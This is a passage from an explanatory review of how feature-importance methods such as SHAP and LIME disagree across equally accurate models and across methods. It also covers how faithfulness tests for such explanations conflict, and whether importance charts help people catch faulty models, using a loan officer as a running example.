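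The flaw in the theorem doesn't invalidate the experimental results, but one of them also needs care. The experiment that the study treats as central trained XGBoost twice on the same data with different random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation. The correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression was only 0.369. The study presents this as proof that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed produces the same model, and the experiment compared that model with itself. XGBoost and the random forest, which are both tree-based, had an average correlation of 0.61 in the larger comparison.

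### Disagreement within one kind of model

In a separate comparison in the same study, which included neural networks, pairs of linear models disagreed substantially in 6.7% of cases, pairs of tree-based models in 10.0%, and pairs of neural networks in 34.4%. The neural-network figure is not far below the 40% to 49% for pairs of models of different kinds. The study acknowledges that this result doesn't fit neatly with its explanation.

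Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, examined where such differences come from. Training a neural network usually involves at least three sources of chance: random starting weights, random ordering of the training cases, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. For each of five datasets, the researchers trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these sources varied, and another pool in which all three did.

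They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best in the pool, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Then they took pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same case and used four explanation methods to measure how many of their most important features the two networks shared.

On the three tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest important features. Varying all the sources of chance at once gave similar results, so the starting weights seem to have caused most of the disagreement. On two image datasets, the effects of the different sources of chance were more alike. Apicella and colleagues used a different type of network for images, so they can't tell whether the data or the network was responsible.

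The number of good models did not reliably indicate how much their importance scores differed. Changing the order of the training cases usually produced more networks within the tolerance than changing the starting weights did, but the importance scores of those networks differed less. A developer who reports that 90 out of 100 retrained models were equally accurate has not shown whether those 90 models have similar importance scores.

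Ganesh and colleagues call a random starting point an arbitrary choice, meaning that a developer can discover its effect only by training several models and comparing them. They distinguish arbitrary choices from intentional ones, which developers make for a known effect, and conventional ones, which follow habit. The loan officer will see only the resulting chart, which may depend on all three kinds of choice.

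Equally accurate models can disagree about which features matter even when they aren't neural networks and their training involves no randomness. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 regularisation strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Regularisation strength controls how heavily training penalises large coefficients. The models were about 98.4% accurate on average, and the most and least regularised groups differed by only 0.21 percentage points.

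Different genes consistently ranked highest in the strongly and weakly regularised models. *HMGCS2* was among the top 50 genes for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits, but never for weakly regularised models. *CCK* was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly regularised models and in 87 for weakly regularised ones. Each list therefore partly reflects the regularisation strength chosen for the regression, and a biologist could mistake that effect for a finding about cancer.

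Bensmail found that averaging the models' importance scores can hide the choice between models instead of removing it. Averages over a typical range of settings shared 41 of their top 50 genes with a single fitted model, and the centre of the range mostly determined which model that was. *HMGCS2* appeared in none of 50 such simulated reports. In a reconstruction of a published study, the averaged list shared at most 23 of its 50 genes with any one of 20 refitted models, so it did not describe any model whose accuracy had been measured.

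The spread of importance scores also depends on which kinds of model are included. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared a Rashomon set of decision trees with one that spanned several kinds of model. The scaled importance of one feature about prior offences was near 0 or near 1 in most of the trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the mixed set. Someone looking only at the trees would have concluded that good models either rely on this feature heavily or hardly use it.

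### Disagreement isn't inevitable

Some groups of equally good models do agree on which features matter most. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that automatically train many models and recommend the best, on 28 datasets. For each Rashomon set, the study measured the largest share of models that had the same feature among their most important. If 40% of the models ranked the most widely shared feature near the top, the disagreement score was 0.6.

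With a small tolerance, AutoGluon's score was close to zero on most datasets, so nearly all of its good models had at least one top feature in common. H2O's scores were much higher. Woźnica and colleagues think the two programs build models in fundamentally different ways. But they used one importance measure for all of AutoGluon's models, while for H2O they used a different measure for neural networks than for other models. This could have added to the disagreement among H2O's models.

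A score of zero is also less reassuring than Woźnica and colleagues suggest when they write that it leaves no room to manipulate the explanation without losing performance. If late payments rank near the top in every good loan model, the score is zero even if income comes second in half the models and the applicant's age comes second in the other half. A lender that preferred not to mention age could pick a model from the first half.

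Choosing among equally accurate models for the sake of their explanations is called x-hacking. For example, a bank might prefer to tell applicants that it refused them because of their credit history rather than their income. The loan officer can't detect this from her display, because the accuracy figure and the importance chart would both be genuine.

### Higher accuracy as a guarantee

The models so far have been about equally accurate. If one of the officer's candidate models were clearly more accurate, trusting its importance scores as well might seem reasonable.

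An early study, Liu and Udell's *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020), appears to support this. Using 25 datasets, they lowered the accuracy of various models by training them on smaller and smaller parts of the data. At each size they drew 200 random samples, fitted the models to each, and compared the feature rankings. As accuracy rose, the rankings became more stable. Trueness, their measure related to the chance of getting the correct top three features, also rose.

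The results don't show that accuracy itself made the rankings better, because the more accurate models also had more training data. More data generally makes a model more accurate and its importance scores less variable, so accuracy and the rankings would improve together even if neither affected the other. The officer's candidate models were trained on the same records, and the study doesn't show which of two such models' importance scores she should rely on.

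Liu and Udell didn't know the correct rankings, so their "trueness" score measures how often a method produces its own most common top three. A method that always gave the same wrong top three would score 100%. The score is therefore only an upper limit on how often the method can be right. If the most common top three appears in 60% of samples, the correct top three can't appear in more than 60%, and it may never appear.

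Their practical advice also depended on how well the models performed, and was more modest than a general rule that accuracy brings reliability. The coefficients of a simple logistic regression gave the best overall rankings by both measures when several kinds of model were highly accurate, but XGBoost with SHAP was best when all the models did badly.

Five years later, a larger study by Gan and colleagues found no association between accuracy and stability. Both findings can be true if extra data improves accuracy and stability together, while differences in accuracy from other causes have little to do with stability. Bensmail's regressions fit this account, since they were 98.4% accurate and still ranked different genes highest.

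The example of the two incomes shows that even perfect accuracy is not enough to choose between the models. If we remove the noise, so that income determines the outcome exactly, all three models make perfect predictions on every case like those in the data, but their importance scores are still 2 and 0, 0 and 2, and 0.5 and 0.5.

Greater accuracy does rule out some models. In the simulation by Biecek and colleagues, the true equation would be more accurate than all four models on a large enough test. A model that misses a strong pattern will usually be less accurate, so a large, well-tested lead in accuracy is a reason to think that the weaker model has left something out. The stronger model's importance scores may still be wrong for some features, and they are least certain for features that can stand in for one another.

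### When different explanations are useful

Models in a Rashomon set need not have the same explanation. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that explanations are valuable because they can distinguish between models that are equally accurate. If one model relies on income and another on sex, their importance charts should differ, and a test that rewarded matching charts would hide the difference an auditor wants to find. Rawal and colleagues call this principle model relativism.

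In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) see the Rashomon effect mainly as an opportunity, because people can choose the model that best suits their other aims without losing performance. A bank could look for a model that is simple enough to check by hand, or one in which an extra late payment never improves an applicant's chances.

These arguments are about which model to use, and a difference between charts can help the officer decide that. Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed explanations as a way to choose between models, and tested whether people could use them that way. The officer may know that applicants exaggerate their incomes, or that the law forbids lenders to use a certain feature, but this knowledge comes from outside the display. If she picks a model because its reliance on late payments seems sensible to her, its chart is no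 new evidence that late payments matter.

Charts used in this way must also be faithful to the model, which Rawal and colleagues accept is not guaranteed. They repeated an attack in which a model discriminates by race or sex in all realistic cases but behaves differently in unrealistic ones. SHAP and LIME rely partly on unrealistic cases, so they can rank a harmless feature as the most important. Rawal and colleagues therefore add a second principle, that an explanation of a real case shouldn't depend on what the model does with cases unlike any in the data.

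They built a test on both principles. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar in those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the case in question. In all ten of their comparisons, the test scored the correct explanation, which named race or sex, higher than the false one. Two older tests, which alter features and measure how the model's output changes, failed in half of theirs.

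The two principles can conflict, however. Past applicants who are most similar in stated income are also most similar in confirmed income. The test would therefore give the same score to an explanation that names stated income and one that names confirmed income, whichever the model uses. That is reasonable as long as the two figures always agree. But the test would not help the bank find out in advance which of its equally accurate models use stated income and would therefore rely on a false figure if an applicant exaggerated.

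## Choosing between explanation methods that disagree about one model

Suppose the bank has settled on one model. Its developers can still give the loan officer two conflicting charts for the same applicant, for example by using SHAP for one and LIME for the other. Differences between models cannot explain this conflict. One chart may be wrong, or both may be right because the methods measure different things.

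### Two SHAP calculations for one prediction

Even two SHAP charts can conflict. An example is the model that uses the income an applicant states on the form and ignores the confirmed income from payslips, although the two always agree. Suppose the bank records each income as 1 for high or 0 for low, half of applicants have high incomes, and the model's output is the stated income, $f = x_1$. An applicant with a high income gets a prediction of 1. The average prediction is 0.5, so SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 between the two features.

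The calculation uses the expected prediction for an applicant whose confirmed income is high and whose stated income is unknown. That prediction is 0.5 if the developers draw the missing value from all applicants, which breaks the correlation, and 1 if they draw it only from applicants with the same confirmed income, which keeps the correlation.

| Order | Stated income, correlation broken | Confirmed income, correlation broken | Stated income, correlation kept | Confirmed income, correlation kept |
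|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income first | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Confirmed income first | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

A feature the model never uses can get a score even if it is an imperfect copy of one the model does use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same model with a second feature that matches the first with probability $p$. For an applicant with two high incomes, a method that keeps the correlation gives the unused second feature a score of $(p - 0.5)/2$. If the two incomes match for 90% of applicants, confirmed income gets 0.2 of the 0.5.

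*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two versions as answers to different questions. Breaking correlations suits the question of how the prediction would change if somebody forced a feature to take another value. Changing the payslip figure alone would not change the prediction, so zero is the right score for confirmed income. Keeping correlations suits the question of how the expected prediction changes when we learn a feature's value. Someone who saw only the payslips could work out the prediction exactly, so confirmed income deserves some credit.

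Researchers disagree about whether to break or keep correlations between features by default. According to the same paper, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking them for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer to keep them in risk management, because breaking them means testing the model on combinations of values that never occur. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the application, and suggest that keeping correlations could help to detect bias. If a lender removes sex from its model but leaves in features correlated with it, sex can still get a nonzero score when correlations are kept, whereas breaking them would always give it zero.

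However, scores that preserve correlations between features also depend on which features the developers include in the chart. If the chart included only stated income, its bar would be 0.5 long. Adding confirmed income halves that bar, even though the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their mortality model, where including body mass index, which the model didn't use, reduced the relative importance of the other features.

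The officer can't tell from the word "SHAP" on a chart, or from the name of the software, which calculation the developers used. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, offers more than one calculation, and that recent releases default to one that breaks the correlations between features.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

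Methods can also disagree when features are uncorrelated, because they can treat interactions between features differently. This matters in the United States, where a creditor that refuses an applicant must state the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered, but it doesn't require a particular method for choosing them.

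*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It compares an applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference profile, uses the Shapley rule to divide the difference among the factors, and reports those with the largest shares. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

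| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries if it used Shapley shares, but credit history and utilisation if it used single changes. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file was wrong, the Shapley notice would give them no reason to check it. Single changes can also mislead. If the 4 points applied when either problem was present, fixing only one would not remove them, so both problems would score zero even though together they add 4 points.

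Changing the reference profile can also change the reasons. Suppose each late payment adds 0.5 to the risk score and each 1,000 less in income adds 0.05. An applicant has two late payments and an income of 30,000. Compared with someone who was barely approved, with no late payments and an income of 32,000, late payments account for 1.0 of the difference in score and income for 0.1. Compared with a strong applicant with no late payments and an income of 60,000, late payments still account for 1.0, but income accounts for 1.5 and becomes the main reason. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a strong reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval.

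### Measuring disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

Almost all of them (24) thought the scores themselves were not comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP reports shares of a prediction. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest (21 people), whether a feature counted for or against the prediction (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of particular features they cared about (16). One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

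Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the $k$ features with the largest scores, ignoring signs when choosing them. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. The other two measures, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the explanations order any chosen set of features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

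These invented scores for one refused applicant show how much the measures can differ. A positive score means the feature raised the predicted chance of repayment.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Debt relative to income | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Income | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Loan amount | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Years in current job | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Both methods rank the same three features highest, so feature agreement is 1. Only income has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Late payments and debt have matching signs but income doesn't, so sign agreement is 2/3. No feature matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Over all five features, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement are both 0.9. Depending on the measure, a developer could report that these charts agree completely or not at all.

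Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. They used enough samples that further sampling hardly changed the scores, so chance explains little of the disagreement. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other.

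Feature agreement was higher, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree. Any two top-five lists drawn from the same seven features must share at least three, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71.

The methods disagreed more about news articles than about the tabular data, possibly because the articles had more features. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists. The news classifier was 91% accurate, compared with 82% to 84% for the models of defendants' risk, so higher accuracy did not bring more agreement. On images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed when they scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

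On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value. This is unsurprising given the formulas, because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two also account for the feature's size or its distance from a baseline. For a logistic regression with a baseline of zero, the rankings within each pair must be identical. The officer therefore can't settle a conflict by counting the methods on each side, because the result would depend on how many similar methods somebody had included.

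### How people chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare explanations of that neural network. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 were data scientists or engineers in industry. Each saw five pairs of bar charts, with a different pair of methods and a different defendant each time. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose, for each pair of methods, the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike. Even so, participants said in 68% of their responses that the charts mostly or completely disagreed.

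Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that included it, but Gradient × Input in only 7%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". They most often chose a method because they thought it was inherently better (33% of cases), for example because its theory was more rigorous or its paper more recent. In 32% of cases one chart matched their intuition better, and in 23% they thought LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data.

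Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky when the model may be faulty. If the network relied on race, a faithful chart would look wrong to anyone who expected a sensible model, and they might choose an unfaithful chart instead. Choosing the more familiar method is no better, because familiarity has nothing to do with the prediction in question.

The researchers also asked participants about their own work, where 14 had encountered disagreements. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses involved an arbitrary rule or no solution. That is 12 of 14 people, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 57% to 98%.

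"Arbitrary" is also a little harsh for some of the rules. A user can't judge a method's faithfulness from good documentation, but can learn from the method's theory which question it answers. One participant who chose "it depends" wanted to know whether the aim was to compare the defendant with a baseline or to understand the model's behaviour close to this case. Asking that is a good way to choose between a Shapley value and a gradient, but a user can't do so if the chart comes without a description of its method.

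### Removing the top-ranked features

When two methods claim to answer the same question, researchers can test which is more faithful. A common test changes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. TalkToModel, a program that answers users' questions about a model in conversation, does this automatically. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, had it run SHAP and four versions of LIME and, unless the user asks for a particular method, show the explanation with the highest score on

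$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k)\bigr|$$

Here $m_k$ selects the top $k$ features, $\epsilon_n$ is random noise the program adds to those features, $N$ is 10,000 and $K$ is half the number of features. If two scores are very close, the program chooses the more stable explanation.

The formula uses predictions but not outcomes, so if the bank discovered that many of its repayment records were wrong, the model's measured accuracy would change but this score would not. None of the tests described here uses accuracy to judge an explanation.

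The result depends on how much noise the test adds. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts 1 whenever $x_1$ is above zero and ignores $x_2$. When both features equal 2, an explanation that names $x_1$ is right and one that names $x_2$ is wrong. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would push $x_1$ below zero only about 2% of the time, and with much less noise both explanations would score zero. Adding enough noise to tell the two explanations apart creates cases unlike any in the data.

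Rawal and colleagues also argue that such tests favour methods that work like the test. LIME relies on altered copies of a case, so it will do well on a test that uses similar copies. As the noise used to alter the copies shrinks, the explanation that scores best approaches the plain gradient. A high score may therefore show only that the method and the test measure the same thing. In their experiments on four standard datasets, two tests of this type even gave random importance scores surprisingly good results.

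A different problem arises when one feature can stand in for another. Suppose a model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score for late payments, high debt or both, and 3 points for a large loan. An applicant with all three scores 7. One explanation of this score names only late payments, and the other names only the large loan.

| Reason named | Risk score after fixing only that problem | Risk score with only that problem left |
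|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 7 | 4 |
| Large loan | 4 | 3 |

The comprehensiveness test removes the named feature and gives a better score if the model's output changes a lot, so it favours the large loan. The sufficiency test keeps only the named feature and gives a better score if the output changes little, so it favours late payments. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third test. They argue that the conflict arises because "late payments mattered" could mean either that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it, and not because of measurement error. Someone therefore has to decide which meaning is intended before testing the explanation.

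### Tests on an overconfident model

A removal test may also fail to distinguish between methods. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features, then audited the explanations of 30 predictions. They replaced the top 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features with their averages and calculated fidelity as 1 minus the relative change in the prediction.

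One XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.992, where 1 means it ranks cases perfectly. SHAP's fidelity score for this model stayed at 0.620 however many features the researchers removed, and LIME's stayed between 0.620 and 0.622. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They argue that when a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, removing any features changes those outputs by about the same fraction. A fidelity score that stays the same can't be used to judge whether SHAP or LIME describes the model better.

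Another possible explanation is that three features carried the whole effect and both methods found them, so removing another 79 made no further difference. Removing three features at random would help to decide between the two explanations. If the score was again about 0.62, the test would be uninformative, but if it was close to 1, both methods would have found features that matter. Overfitting may not fully explain the flat score, because a version of the model trained to overfit less had an equally flat score of about 0.71.

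The audit also shows that such a score is easy to misread. Ralinirina and colleagues treat values near 1 as good, but their formula gives a value near 1 when removing the top features hardly changes the prediction. For their neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by about 2%, and removing SHAP's changed it by 16%, which suggests that SHAP found the more influential features. Yet LIME has the higher overall Trust Score, the average of fidelity and stability, at 0.81 against 0.73 for SHAP. If a larger change counted as better, SHAP would score 0.47 and LIME 0.43.

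### Comparing explanations with a known answer

Removal tests can at best show that one explanation is better than another. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that most measures give only a rough idea of how methods compare, because nobody knows the right scores. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model or simulating data for which they know the right scores.

Anyone who benchmarks explanation methods has to decide which importance scores are correct. Rawal and colleagues object that benchmarks often treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct scores for every case. SHAP would lose marks on such a benchmark for correctly giving an average income a score of zero, while a plain gradient would get full marks because it reports the coefficients.

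Benchmarks that compare only the order and signs of the scores also miss large differences between models. Rawal and colleagues describe three models with two coefficients each: 0.99 and 0.01; 0.99 and 0.98; and 0.02 and 0.01. An explanation that ranks the features correctly gets the same mark for all three, even if it greatly exaggerates how much more one feature matters than the other.

Simulated data can also test the wrong thing. In the cancer simulation by Chen and colleagues, the SHAP version that did better can credit genes the model doesn't use. Finding those genes is useful to a biologist, but it doesn't make the explanation more faithful to the model.

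### Tests that use real cases or several models

Rawal and colleagues' own test, described earlier, uses similar real cases for comparison and needs neither invented cases nor known answers. They applied it to four conflicting explanations of one diabetes prediction, using the top four features and the five most similar cases. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4.

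With only five similar cases, SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients depends on a single patient. The test also ignores the signs of the scores, as does the one in TalkToModel. SHAP showed body mass index counting against diabetes and Integrated Gradients showed it counting in favour, but we can't tell from the scores which was right. Most of the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' interviews would have considered this difference in sign a serious conflict.

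In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) instead checked whether explanations fit the behaviour of many models. They trained 85 models to predict house prices and 85 to predict wine quality. They used the models' performance only to select those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 house-price models and 27 wine-quality models. They then shifted one feature at a time and compared the effect with the SHAP and LIME scores.

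Shifting the top-ranked feature usually moved the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one. The exceptions were 6% of the house-price cases for both methods, and 26% of the wine cases for SHAP and 20% for LIME. Scores close to zero were less reliable. Depending on the method and dataset, 26% to 33% of the features with such scores still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the tolerance.

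Spieker and colleagues warn that a failed test doesn't prove an explanation wrong, since a feature with a low score may still matter through its interactions with other features. With SHAP, a feature may also score low because its value is average.

Spieker and colleagues' tests across models are harder still to interpret. When an explanation method ranks different features first for two models, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. SHAP failed this test for 76% of such pairs on house prices and 66% on wine, not much better than random scores would do. The researchers suspect that many of the differences between the SHAP explanations came from the method rather than the models.

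This test barely applied to LIME on the wine data, because LIME named the same top feature for more than 99% of pairs. One feature may dominate in all 27 models, or LIME may hide differences between them. LIME got a perfect score when Spieker and colleagues counted every pair, including those with the same top feature, but a method that named the same feature for every model without examining any of them would also get a perfect score.

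## Whether importance scores help people catch a bad model or a wrong prediction

Even if the loan officer's chart is faithful and its method is clearly labelled, she still has to decide whether to use the model and whether to follow its prediction for a particular applicant. Researchers can test whether importance scores help with these decisions by giving people models and predictions known to be wrong.

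### Choosing between models that accuracy can't separate

The best evidence in favour of importance scores comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who built pairs of models that looked equally good but weren't. The models classified product reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added ten meaningless features to the data. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 20% of the reviews in one class and 10% in the other, so a model could gain accuracy by using it. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it was useless. The researchers then trained random forests until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%.

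The "user" in this experiment was a program. It looked at the explanations of a few validation reviews, marked any meaningless features that appeared in them, and counted how many of each model's predictions depended on the marked features. It then chose the model with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, the program picked the better model more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. It did best when an algorithm chose reviews whose explanations together covered as many important features as possible.

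The program could pick out the meaningless features only because the researchers had identified them for it. The experiment shows that LIME's scores contained the information needed to choose correctly, but it doesn't show that a person would have found that information.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people, using the classifier that separates texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. They compared the original with a version trained after they had removed many misleading words:

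| | Original model | Cleaned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out newsgroup texts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw explanations of two models' predictions for six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each, and said which model would do better in the real world. The worse model had the higher held-out accuracy. Each combination of explanation method and way of choosing documents had 100 participants. Participants were good at identifying the better model with every combination, and best with LIME and selected documents.

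Other workers then improved the original model. Ten people each read explanations of ten documents and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the model without each person's words, which produced ten new models. Five new people worked on each of those models, and five more on each of the next 50. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants did not know that these pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The participants largely agreed on which words to delete, and at least half of them chose 174 of the roughly 200 words deleted.

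In a third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 photographs to train a model to distinguish wolves from huskies. Snow appeared behind every wolf and no husky, and the model learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions, eight of which were right. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of the photographs had influenced the predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

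In all these experiments, the person or program judging the model already knew which features should not matter. The students, for example, knew that snow is not part of a wolf. When the importance scores showed that the model used snow, they could use that knowledge to recognize the problem.

### Faults the user does not suspect

Some faults are harder to recognise, such as when a model for detecting hip fractures relies on which scanner took the X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) mention this example in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, which examines whether explanations can reveal such a fault to someone who is not looking for it.

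They trained neural networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a misleading signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

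They then used four methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, to produce heatmaps showing the importance of each part of an image. When an image contained the tag, the faulty network's heatmap usually highlighted it, so a user who already suspected the tag could find evidence against the network. But the heatmaps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even to somebody looking for it.

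However, the heatmaps of networks without this fault highlighted the tag too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. On the dog photographs, heatmaps made with plain gradients scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the network relied on it. On the hand X-rays, the faulty network scored higher, as expected, but the difference was small (0.65 against 0.56).

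A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where there is no tag to highlight. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on such images had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. The heatmaps therefore differed, but a user with only one network has no sound one to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may still be able to reveal unsuspected signals, but its evaluation also compares explanations from models with and without the fault, which most users can't do.

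Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants read a warning about possible misleading signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
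|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts clearly rejected the faulty model. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as a striped pattern, and the method can test only concepts that somebody has thought to specify.

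Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, but the heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt. Unwarned participants who saw them gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions, and the difference was statistically significant. Still, 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who received that rating might well release the model.

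The bars in a loan model's chart have names, which makes some faults easier to notice than in a heatmap. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome. A long bar labelled "patient ID" would look wrong to almost anybody. A fault in the values of a sensible feature is much harder to notice. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did not question the ages the researchers had altered, even with a detailed chart, and a single bar labelled "age" would have looked normal.

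### Better decisions without catching more errors

A sound model still makes some wrong predictions, and the officer wants to know which ones to reject. Experiments on this question usually measure how many final decisions people get right, but this number can rise without people getting better at spotting errors.

Suppose the officer follows 70% of the model's predictions, whether they are right or wrong, and does the opposite the rest of the time. Of 400 predictions, 340 are right and 60 are wrong. If a chart persuades her to follow 80% of predictions instead, her results change as follows:

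| | Follows 70% | Follows 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 238 | 272 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 18 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 256 (64%) | 284 (71%) |

The user's accuracy rises by seven points, but she now catches fewer of the model's errors. She could have reached 85% accuracy by following every prediction and ignoring the chart.

Something like this may have happened in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, where the model was far more accurate than the participants. According to *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), the explanations and other additions made people more willing to accept the model's predictions, correct or not. Since 87% of the predictions were correct, accepting more of them improved the results.

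To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers need to look at right and wrong predictions separately. They also need a comparison group that sees predictions without explanations. Without that group, they may credit the explanation with a gain that came from the prediction.

### Seeing the whole formula

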